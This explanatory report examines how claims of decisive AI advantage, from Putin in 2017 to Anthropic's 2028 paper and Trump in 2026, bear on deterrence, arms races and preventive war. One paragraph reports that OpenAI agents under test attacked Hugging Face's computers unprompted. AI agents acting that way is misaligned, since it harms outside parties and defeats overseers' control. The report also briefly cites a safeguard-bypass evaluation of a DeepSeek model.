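# How claims of decisive military and economic advantage from AI affect international stability

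## What has been claimed for an AI lead, and the terms needed to judge it

Since 2017, heads of government, officials, company executives and essayists have argued that the country leading in artificial intelligence (AI) will gain lasting military or economic superiority over its rivals. In this report, a *dominance claim* is a public statement of that view. If such claims are true, the balance of power among states, including nuclear-armed ones, may depend on who builds the most capable systems first. Even if the claims are false, governments may act on them by spending more on AI, cutting rivals off from advanced chips or, in the worst case, attacking a rival before it pulls ahead.

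Some claims about an AI lead concern AI in general, or the chips it runs on. Others concern *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work, or *superintelligence*, which would far exceed them. The claim that a lead in chips matters is much weaker than the claim that superintelligence will determine who rules.

### Official claims from 2017 to 2026

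On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, spoke to schoolchildren in the Yaroslavl region in a lesson that pupils across the country could watch online. *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (Associated Press, 2017) quotes him as warning that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". He also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how, which the fuller version carried by GantNews shows him comparing to the nuclear technology Russia already shares. He predicted that drones would fight the wars of the future, and that a side whose drones had lost would have to surrender. Putin described what a leader in AI would gain, but he did not announce that Russia meant to be that leader. The occasion is another reason not to read too much into one sentence. His opening remarks, transcribed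 in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), are largely advice about choosing a profession, and when he spoke there of competition he added that he did not mean enemies.

Five years later, in September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned what he called a "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States had settled for staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He listed AI as one of several computing technologies, and he put biotechnology and clean energy on the same level as computing. He argued that advances in computing bring economic growth and drive military modernisation, and said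 that export controls had already forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment.

Talk of an "AI race" was common before 2024, but it was often unclear whether people meant anything more than ordinary commercial competition. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, writes that this changed in 2024, mainly because of two essays. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed the *entente strategy*, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear AI lead and uses it to set the terms for other states.

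The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what most writers call superintelligence. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can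 often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military.

In July 2025 the Trump administration made global dominance in AI its declared policy aim. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Donald Trump that national security requires the United States to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which researchers at the think tank CNAS reproduce with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), says the country is in a race for global dominance in AI because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". On the plan's official website, *AI Action Plan*, "security" replaces "military". Much of the plan's foreign policy seeks market share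 by pressing other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards.

Trump stated the claim briefly in September 2026, when he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on his social network. He added that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to do so. Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that he was attacking calls for AI regulation. Amodei and other executives had called for a slowdown that weekend, and Trump replied that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president.

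### Useful, decisive, permanent

These claims about an AI lead come in three strengths. The weakest is that a lead is *useful*, in that it brings growth, better weapons or influence over standards, as a lead in aircraft or machine tools does. A stronger claim is that the lead is *decisive*, meaning that the leader could impose its will on the others. The strongest is that the lead is also *permanent*, meaning that no rival could ever undo it.

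The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for a decisive lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Mateusz illustrates how high this bar is with countries that fell short of it. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not get the political outcome it wanted. Iraq is the weakest of these three cases, since American forces did bring down the government there but could not control what followed. He also cites the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have repelled outsiders with stone-age weapons. That example is limited, because no modern state has much to gain on the island and outsiders have mostly chosen to leave it alone.

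More usefully, he points out that a country could gain a substantial advantage that still falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. It might be able to win a war against any coalition, but only with heavy losses. Or it might bargain from a stronger position and still have to compromise. A newspaper could fairly describe the country in either case as having "won the AI race".

Getting from decisive to permanent takes further steps. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct them from the writings of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and others. One of the four authors, Andrea Miotti, heads a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so this is a reconstruction by critics, though they quote their opponents at length. It runs roughly like this:

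1. AI systems take over the work of AI research. Progress no longer waits on human researchers, and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it.
2. The leader turns its AI to weapons, among them drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear strike.
3. The leader uses force, or the threat of it, to shut down every other AI programme.

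In this argument, the lead is permanent for two reasons: the gap keeps widening (step 1), and the leader stops anyone else from trying to catch up (step 3). Someone could accept one reason without the other. If the gap does not widen on its own, permanence depends entirely on the leader being willing and able to coerce nuclear-armed states. The argument also assumes that the people who build a superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues treat the belief that the builders would lose control as a separate doctrine, in which no state wins.

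| Who | Lead in what | Strength of claim | Kind of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2017 | AI | Decisive | World rule; his one example is military |
| Sullivan, 2022 | Chips and other basic technologies | Useful | Economic and military |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Superintelligence | Decisive, and meant to last | Economic and military |
| Amodei, 2024 | Powerful AI | Decisive, perhaps permanent | Economic and military |
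| The Commission, 2024 | AGI | Decisive by implication | Mainly military, to judge by the analogy |
| Action Plan, 2025 | AI | Useful, with dominance as the goal | Economic and military |
| Trump, 2026 | AI | Decisive | Unstated |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Commission set Congress a goal and did not forecast what AGI would do, so its claim has to be inferred from its comparison with the atomic bomb. The Action Plan is harder to classify because it uses the language of domination, but the benefits it promises are standards, growth and military improvements, all of which fit a lead that is merely useful. It also likens the AI race to the space race, which the United States won without gaining any power to dictate to Moscow.

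No official in the list claimed outright that a lead would be permanent. Trump's wish to "maintain" dominance comes nearest, but a lead that has to be maintained can be lost. Sullivan said explicitly that there was "nothing inevitable" about America's advantage and that it had to be renewed. Some essayists and companies did make claims of permanence, though often in careful wording. Amodei wrote that democracies "may be able to" turn AI superiority into a durable advantage, and that an "eternal 1991" was the optimistic outcome. Anthropic was less careful when it was raising money. In a pitch deck cited by Amadori and colleagues, it wrote that whichever company trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for any other company to catch up in later cycles.

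### The vocabulary of war and deterrence

The debate about AI raises an older question, which is whether a lead of any strength makes war more or less likely. Most of the terms for discussing it come from the study of nuclear weapons.

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker who cannot find them cannot destroy them and must expect retaliation. AI might do the most damage to this capability by making submarines easier to find. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years later, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment.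 They wrote the paper for OpenAI, which sells the kind of system they describe, and they offer no evidence that research would speed up that much.

*Strategic stability* is the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first, or to build up its forces in fear of being struck. It usually depends on both sides having secure second-strike forces. If two rivals instead kept all their missiles at a few bases that the other could hit, each would do better in a crisis by firing first, and each would know that the other had the same incentive. A war could then start even if neither wanted one.

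A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built interceptors around Moscow to defend the city against missiles. American planners saw this as a threat to their ability to retaliate, and responded partly by putting several warheads on each missile so that enough would get through. Rivals that expand or improve their weapons in response to one another in this way are in an *arms race*.

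A *preventive war* is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In 1914, part of the German leadership favoured an early war because it expected Russian rearmament to leave Germany at a hopeless disadvantage within a few years. A *pre-emptive* attack responds to an attack thought to be imminent, as Israel argued when it struck Egypt's airfields in June 1967 with Egyptian troops massed in the Sinai. A rival that feared American superintelligence would usually face no imminent attack, so its motive for striking would be preventive and based on a forecast.

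When two sides fail to make a deal that both would prefer to war, the reason is often a *commitment problem*, meaning that one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger. In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded border territory and islands from Finland and offered other land in exchange. Finnish leaders had reason to fear that giving up defensible ground would leave them less able to refuse the next demand, and nothing Stalin promised could remove that fear. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union invaded at the end of November. A country on the verge of a decisive AI lead that promised to leave others alone would face a similar problem. Even if it was sincere, the others would still have to ask what would make it keep the promise five years later.

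### How a statement can matter apart from the technology

Politicians' slogans about AI might affect security in at least three ways, even when they are exaggerated.

Most simply, a claim about an AI lead may reveal what a government intends. Sullivan's speech, in which he dropped the sliding scale, gave close readers in Beijing some warning of the export controls that followed. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department issued sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

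A statement may also change a rival's estimate of the future. A state's decision to start a preventive war depends on what it expects, and foreign governments have a limited view of what American AI companies are doing. If an American president tells them that whoever wins AI wins everything, and that his country is winning, some of them may revise their forecasts. Mateusz makes this argument about the Commission. As he read the evidence in early 2025, China had shown little sign of seeking AI for world domination, and an American crash programme might start the race that the Commission said it was responding to. In an extreme case, he argues, China might attack first if it believed the United States was about to gain decisive power. These risks exist even if the belief is false. Both countries could spend years racing for decisive AI that turns out to be out of reach, and end up in a standoff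 more dangerous than the one they started from.

It is uncertain how much of this a statement alone can do. Claims are easy to make, every government knows that others boast, and a rival will learn more from data centres, budgets and export rules than from a social media post. The effect of words is also hard to separate from that of the technology, since the boldest claims tend to come when AI is advancing fast. *Putin says the country that perfects AI will be 'ruler'* (Engadget, 2017) carried a post that Elon Musk wrote three days after Putin's lesson, which said that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The post shows that people noticed Putin's remark, but it is not evidence that any government changed its plans.

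These claims were also meant for audiences at home. The Commission was writing for the people who vote on budgets, and a comparison with the Manhattan Project helps justify a large funding request. Trump was arguing against regulation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made a milder form of the same argument in the Senate in May 2023, when he warned that regulation could slow American industry enough for China to get ahead. Such claims can influence spending and laws even if no one abroad believes them. But foreign officials read them too, and can't be sure which ones were meant only for voters.

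### Three positions

There are three broad views of how claims of decisive advantage from AI bear on international stability. The first is that a clear lead, held by the right states, would keep the peace, because rivals could not hope to win and would do better to accept the leader's terms. The second is that pursuing such a lead is itself the danger, because it gives rivals a reason to sabotage or attack the leader while they still can. The third is that the claims are overstated and do harm because people believe them.

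The first two positions both assume that a decisive advantage is possible and that governments will come to recognise this, but they disagree about what a frightened rival would do. The sceptics doubt that such an advantage is possible at all. They can still worry about war, because a rival may attack to prevent an advantage that would never have arrived.

Mateusz splits the case for racing into four theses that people usually accept together. The first is that it is possible in principle to build AI that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that it would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to have that advantage. The third is that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost. The fourth is that trying remains its best option even after rivals respond. Someone can accept the first three and still reject the fourth, which is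 roughly the position of those who fear a first strike. Sceptics usually accept the first two and reject the third.

Several of the disputed points are questions of fact, at least in principle. Could AI find the submarines and stop the missiles that nuclear deterrence depends on? How long would a lead last before the technology spread to rival states and eroded it, and would the technology spread through the leader's own economy and armed forces in time to benefit them? Both kinds of spread are called *diffusion*. How have Russia and China responded to American claims, and did the Soviet Union respond the same way before them? The last question is whether a state with such a lead could make promises that other states would have reason to believe.

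## The case that a democratic lead makes the world safer

The argument that a lead in AI would keep the peace rests on an older idea, that a government weighs the prize against the risk before attacking another. In the simplest version, it attacks if p × V is greater than C, where p is its chance of winning, V is the value it places on the prize, and C is the cost of the war. Suppose a government values a disputed island at 100 and expects a war to cost 30. If it thinks it has an even chance of winning, the expected gain is 50 and it attacks. If the defender is so far ahead that the chance falls to 10%, the expected gain is only 10 and it does not attack, even though it values the island as much as before.

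Parity also makes it easier to miscalculate. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two states disagree about which of them is stronger. They have less to disagree about when one is plainly ahead. On this reasoning, an ambitious rival is more tempted to attack an equal than a state that is clearly stronger.

A dictatorship with a wide lead would deter attacks on itself just as well, so the argument also needs the premise that democracies would use their superiority to prevent wars rather than start them. The formula also leaves out the fear of a government that expects the leading state to crush it later. Such a government loses something by waiting, which may change its decision about whether to attack.

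### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself. If he is right, the outcome depends on who has the technology and how they use it. He proposed an entente strategy of several steps, each making the next possible.

The coalition of democracies first secures the supply chain for AI, especially advanced chips and the machines that make them. It then builds larger AI systems as fast as it can and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to the same chips and machines. Amodei thought that even a temporary lead would be enough. The coalition uses its lead to gain military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to more and more countries in return for their support. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme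 of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. As more states join, the holdouts become isolated. Eventually, even the most hostile of them would do better to give up the competition in return for the same benefits than to fight a stronger opponent.

The "entente" strategy aims to end the rivalry by making it pointless. Amodei said this would be very difficult and that balancing incentives and pressure would take great wisdom. In his critique, *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark writes that others privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

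The case for a coalition also has supporters outside the AI companies. Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, April 2025) describes the stakes of Chinese-American competition in AI as "world-altering". In a report for the Hoover Institution, Zelikow (2024) argued that the United States should work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. He called for a defensive programme designed around the coalition's security as well as America's, because other leaders would put their own countries first. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds the practical argument that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

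By June 2026 Amodei had restated the idea in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million of them on military strategy, another 10 million on making drones, and so on. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members of his proposed coalition would share chips freely with one another, deny them to adversaries and defend one another with AI. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt common safety rules. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

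This version is milder than the one from 2024. It lists "mutual defense" as an aim instead of military superiority. But the comparison with the Marines implies much the same superiority, and Amodei still wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear.

He has also tried to say what a democracy may do with such power. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he ruled out using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against a democracy's own people. He also worried that a handful of people might control an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He allowed much more abroad, and wanted democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". That goes beyond deterrence, and the Chinese government could read it as a plan to overthrow them.

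### Aschenbrenner and the decisive months

Aschenbrenner had made a starker case in June 2024, in the chapter of *Situational Awareness* called "The Free World Must Prevail". He expected automated AI research to compress a decade of progress into a year or less. At that speed, he argued, a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring a victory as lopsided as the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost a few hundred soldiers.

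Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner had to explain why the comparison would also apply to a nuclear-armed country. He claimed that the advantage would hold even against a nuclear deterrent, because the leading country could find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones, and build enormous numbers of interceptors. None of these capabilities exists today in the form he described. His claim depends on his earlier argument that research will speed up so much that decades of military invention will happen within a few years. A reader who doubts that argument has little reason to accept his claim about nuclear deterrents.

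He was also sceptical of arms control. He argued that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see what it could win, and that in a tight race either side could break an agreement and pull ahead before the other could respond. He wanted the United States instead to get far enough ahead that everyone could see it would win, and then to offer China a deal in which America would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to use superintelligence offensively. He meant the offer partly to prevent a last desperate attack on American projects. But it would come only after China had lost most of its chance to stop those projects, so it does little to prevent an earlier attack, when attacking would be most useful.

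Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in AI, having founded an investment firm focused on AGI in the year he published the essay.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

The fullest recent statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. It describes two scenarios for a world with transformative AI and attributes the difference between them mainly to what American policymakers do in 2026.

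Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months" and admits that such estimates are uncertain. It believes that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. The argument depends on *compute*, meaning the chips that train and run AI models. According to an analysis the company cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. In Anthropic's view, Chinese companies have stayed close despite this by smuggling chips, renting American ones in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of better ones, which is called *distillation*. It expects the gap to grow if governments close these channels. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods and models, and those models help build their successors.

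The company describes the competition as having four fronts, and says that the first matters most.

| Front | If America has a commanding lead | If China is neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence: who builds the most capable models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing | Chinese models are only a few months behind |
| Domestic adoption: who puts AI to use at home | AI drives rapid growth in the United States | China adopts slightly weaker models faster, including in its armed forces |
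| Global distribution: whose AI the world economy runs on | Chinese firms compete only in a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Resilience: who stays politically stable during the change | Not described | Not described |

Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it expects an ongoing contest for advantage, not a finish line after which one side has won for good. In the terms of the previous section, this is a claim that a lead is very useful and perhaps decisive, but not permanent. The company makes stronger claims in the rest of the paper, where it calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and expects the advantage in compute to become a "durable lead in AI itself". If a lead compounds in that way, one side may clearly win even without a formal finish line.

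The paper says little about war and peace. In its good scenario, one sentence describes an overwhelming American advantage in AI as "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Anthropic doesn't explain which aggression it would deter, or how Beijing would respond while the gap was opening. The paper gives more space to the benefits of a lead short of war, such as better cyberdefence and more leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. It also argues that a lead of a few months matters more than it used to, because a government could deploy a new model's military capabilities within weeks.

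Anthropic has a large commercial stake in its recommendations. It wants tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government support for exports of American AI. These measures would hold back its Chinese competitors, protect its models from imitation and help it find customers abroad, whether or not they made war less likely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that by September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion.

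Anthropic's representatives have emphasized chips for some time. Testifying for the company in the Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Harvey (2026), in *Anthropic CEO*, reports that Amodei compared selling American chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

### Buying time for safety

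Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both argue that a wide lead would make AI itself safer. A country two years ahead could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be well in front, while a country two months ahead might release the model untested to keep its lead. Anthropic expects a close race to pressure companies to skip precautions and to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks Beijing would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States were far ahead. The think tank IFP similarly recommends extending the American lead so that Washington has "more time and leverage" to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research.

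Anthropic's evidence suggests that Chinese developers took fewer precautions than American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government evaluation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American companies stay ahead, but they don't show that a narrow gap made anyone less careful.

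The companies at the frontier also compete with one another, and most of them are American. In Anthropic's good scenario, every leading developer is based in the United States. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could then be two years ahead of China but within a few weeks of each other. They would still face pressure to release quickly, because any company that used the national lead to slow down would risk falling behind the others.

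In July 2026, while the United States was ahead of China, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were being tested, and nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei took the incident as a warning to the whole industry, including his own company, which had disclosed similar but less severe incidents.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

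Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Companies give independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that outsiders can check whether they keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
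2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step would address competition among American companies by letting them all slow down together. The third would only partly address competition with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the essay's four levels of possible cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

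Amodei's proposed AI slowdown does not require China's agreement. However, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he made it conditional on the United States and its allies keeping their lead over China. To preserve that lead, he wanted Washington to bar sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan's (2026) *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The plan would slow American development through an agreement among companies, and Chinese development by restricting access to the hardware needed to go faster.

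Amodei needs both halves because a slowdown alone could erase the American lead. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In May his company had estimated the lead at several months and hoped to extend it to one to two years by 2028. If the United States slowed by a year or two while China kept its pace, it would use up even the lead the company hoped for.

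ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to think that Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did. Chinese companies save time by following closely behind: they learn from American models, use methods that American companies have already proved, and train on similar data. If this gives them six months of progress, and American companies held each new model back for six more months of testing, the gap might hardly change, because Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to learn from. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more, but according to ChinaTalk they would probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so losing a large share of its compute would set a company back less than one might expect.

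The argument that delaying American releases would also slow Chinese progress is the best available answer to the objection that slowing down means losing, though it relies on estimates of how much Chinese companies depend on American ones. It also partly conflicts with the advice to cut off distillation. If Washington did cut it off, Chinese progress would depend less on American releases, so delaying them would slow it less.

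Others accept that the lead is short and conclude that America must not slow down. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, said the country was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) contrasts Trump's refusal to slow down with Amodei's position, but both men treat falling behind China as a danger.

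In November, Amodei again argued for both caution and a lead over China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also conceded that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, even if it uses its position to set an example of caution. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. The same may be true of countries. If the United States widens its lead to gain time for caution, it also gives China a reason to hurry.

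## The case that a bid for dominance gives rivals reason to strike first

If China's leaders believed that an American lead in AI would soon leave them defenceless, they might not only speed up their own work but also attack while they still had the means. Some critics of the race accept, at least for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner and Amodei's claims about the power of superintelligence. They conclude that racing to build it is self-defeating, because a more powerful advantage gives rivals a stronger reason to stop another country from gaining it.

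Their reasoning draws on a theory in political science that treats war as a failure of bargaining.

### Why a declining state attacks

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division must leave both of them better off than fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) proves this for two states that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each state has an even chance of winning all of it, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. If one state offers the other 0.4, the other has nothing to gain by fighting, and the first state keeps 0.6. That is 0.2 more than it would get by fighting, and equals the value the war would have destroyed.

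*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why wars happen. One is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they would have dismissed a boast and proof would have revealed the war plan.

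Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect AI to make such disagreements more common. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no good way to count AI, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often misleading. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

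Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about anything. Powell traces several kinds of commitment problem to one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot guarantee that it will leave its neighbour alone afterwards.

For example, two states share the income from an oilfield, worth 1 per period for five periods. A war would settle who gets the income for all five periods and would cost each side 0.1. One of the states is in decline. Its chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but falls to 0.1 from the next period.

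If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4. To prevent this, the rising state can offer at most all of this period's income, which is 1. After that, the declining state can only threaten a war it would probably lose. With four periods left, that war would be worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the rising state has no reason to give the declining state more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to the declining state, so it attacks.

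Splitting the income equally in every period would give each state 2.5, which is more than the 2.4 that either can expect from war. But the declining state can foresee that once the rising state has grown strong, keeping to the equal split would bring the rising state 2 over the remaining four periods, while a war would bring it 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 = 3.5.

Changing one number at a time shows what drives the result.

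| Change to the example | War now | Best possible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.3 | Attack |
| Only two periods are at stake | 0.9 | 1 | Peace is possible |
| The chance of winning falls only to 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Peace is possible |
| War costs each side 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace is possible |

With only two periods, the declining state has little future to protect. If its chance of winning a war falls only to 0.4, the rising state's lead is useful but not decisive, and the declining state can still bargain. It fights when it expects to lose most of its power for a long time. A claim of decisive and lasting advantage therefore gives a rival much more reason to fight than a boast about better chips or faster growth.

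The declining state doesn't have to be certain of its decline to attack. Suppose it thinks its chance of winning may fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.5. With the original numbers, it attacks if it puts the probability of the fall above about 31%. Speeches and policy papers that raise its estimate from 20% to 40% can therefore cause a war, even if the decline would never have happened.

It is doubtful how far speeches alone can give a rival reason to strike first. Fearon shows that a rival should learn nothing about a state's willingness to fight from an announcement made without risk or sacrifice, because every state would announce whatever got it the best deal. Claims about future AI differ somewhat, since a government that feared a preventive attack would want to play down its prospects. A rival might therefore think a boast accidentally revealed what the government believes, but it might also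 dismiss the boast as campaign talk.

A high cost of war has the opposite effect. When war costs 2, the declining state would rather submit than fight, so it keeps the peace even though it will receive nothing after the first period. A nuclear war would cost far more, which is the best reason to expect that China would not start one over AI. But this deters only attacks likely to lead to nuclear war. If a rival believed it could cripple an American project at low cost, for example with a cyberattack, the first row of the table would describe its situation.

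### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to the proposal for an AI Manhattan Project. Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, the group that published Mateusz's analysis. Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from those who want to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which they don't try to prove, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then ask what a government that believed both would do if it were behind.

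Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would have reason to attack. China and Russia rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation for their security, and a decisive American advantage would by definition remove that threat. They could try to stop the American project before it was finished by destroying the data centres and chip factories it needed. They would not have to use nuclear weapons, or could hope to use only a few small ones. If they thought Washington also wanted to avoid a nuclear war, they might expect a limited attack to stay limited. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, but it would be preventive.

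Those who make this case also point to what advocates of a lead have published. A Chinese official who wants to know what America would do with superintelligence can read what Amodei wrote about "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991". The reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed is unlikely to reassure him.

Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

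1. **Its rivals have not noticed what is at stake.** But then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
2. **It hides its progress.** Katzke and Futerman think this very unlikely, because the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and staff would give it away.
3. **Its rivals expect to win.** They would then have little reason to attack, but the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

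The last condition weakens the argument that a wide lead allows time for caution, because a lead wide enough for careful testing would also show China that it was losing. Espionage creates a similar difficulty, since the lead is worth little if China can keep up by stealing American models, but China has more reason to attack if it can't.

The argument is weakest on timing. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because otherwise other countries would keep up or intervene early. But a sudden leap might be over before Beijing had noticed it, agreed on what it meant and prepared an attack. A preventive attack therefore requires progress slow enough for rivals to see but fast enough to alarm them. Progress may fall within that range, but the range is narrower than the paper suggests.

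Proponents of this argument cite a war game about a race to advanced AI as evidence that states would strike first at a rival seeking dominance. In the game, the runners-up regularly attacked the leader. Its designers wanted, among other things, to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The results suggest that people find the reasoning for attacking natural once they are put in that situation, but are weak evidence of how often governments would end up in it.

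### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of attack as a reason for a treaty, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the same danger could keep the peace. They propose *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), under which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to it. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

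Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, founded a drone company, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sold services to the American military, when the paper came out. The paper also recommends that governments adopt AI weapons and manufacture drones at home, which would benefit businesses like Schmidt's and Wang's. Its proposal for deterrence through sabotage is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would make large AI projects riskier for all their investors.

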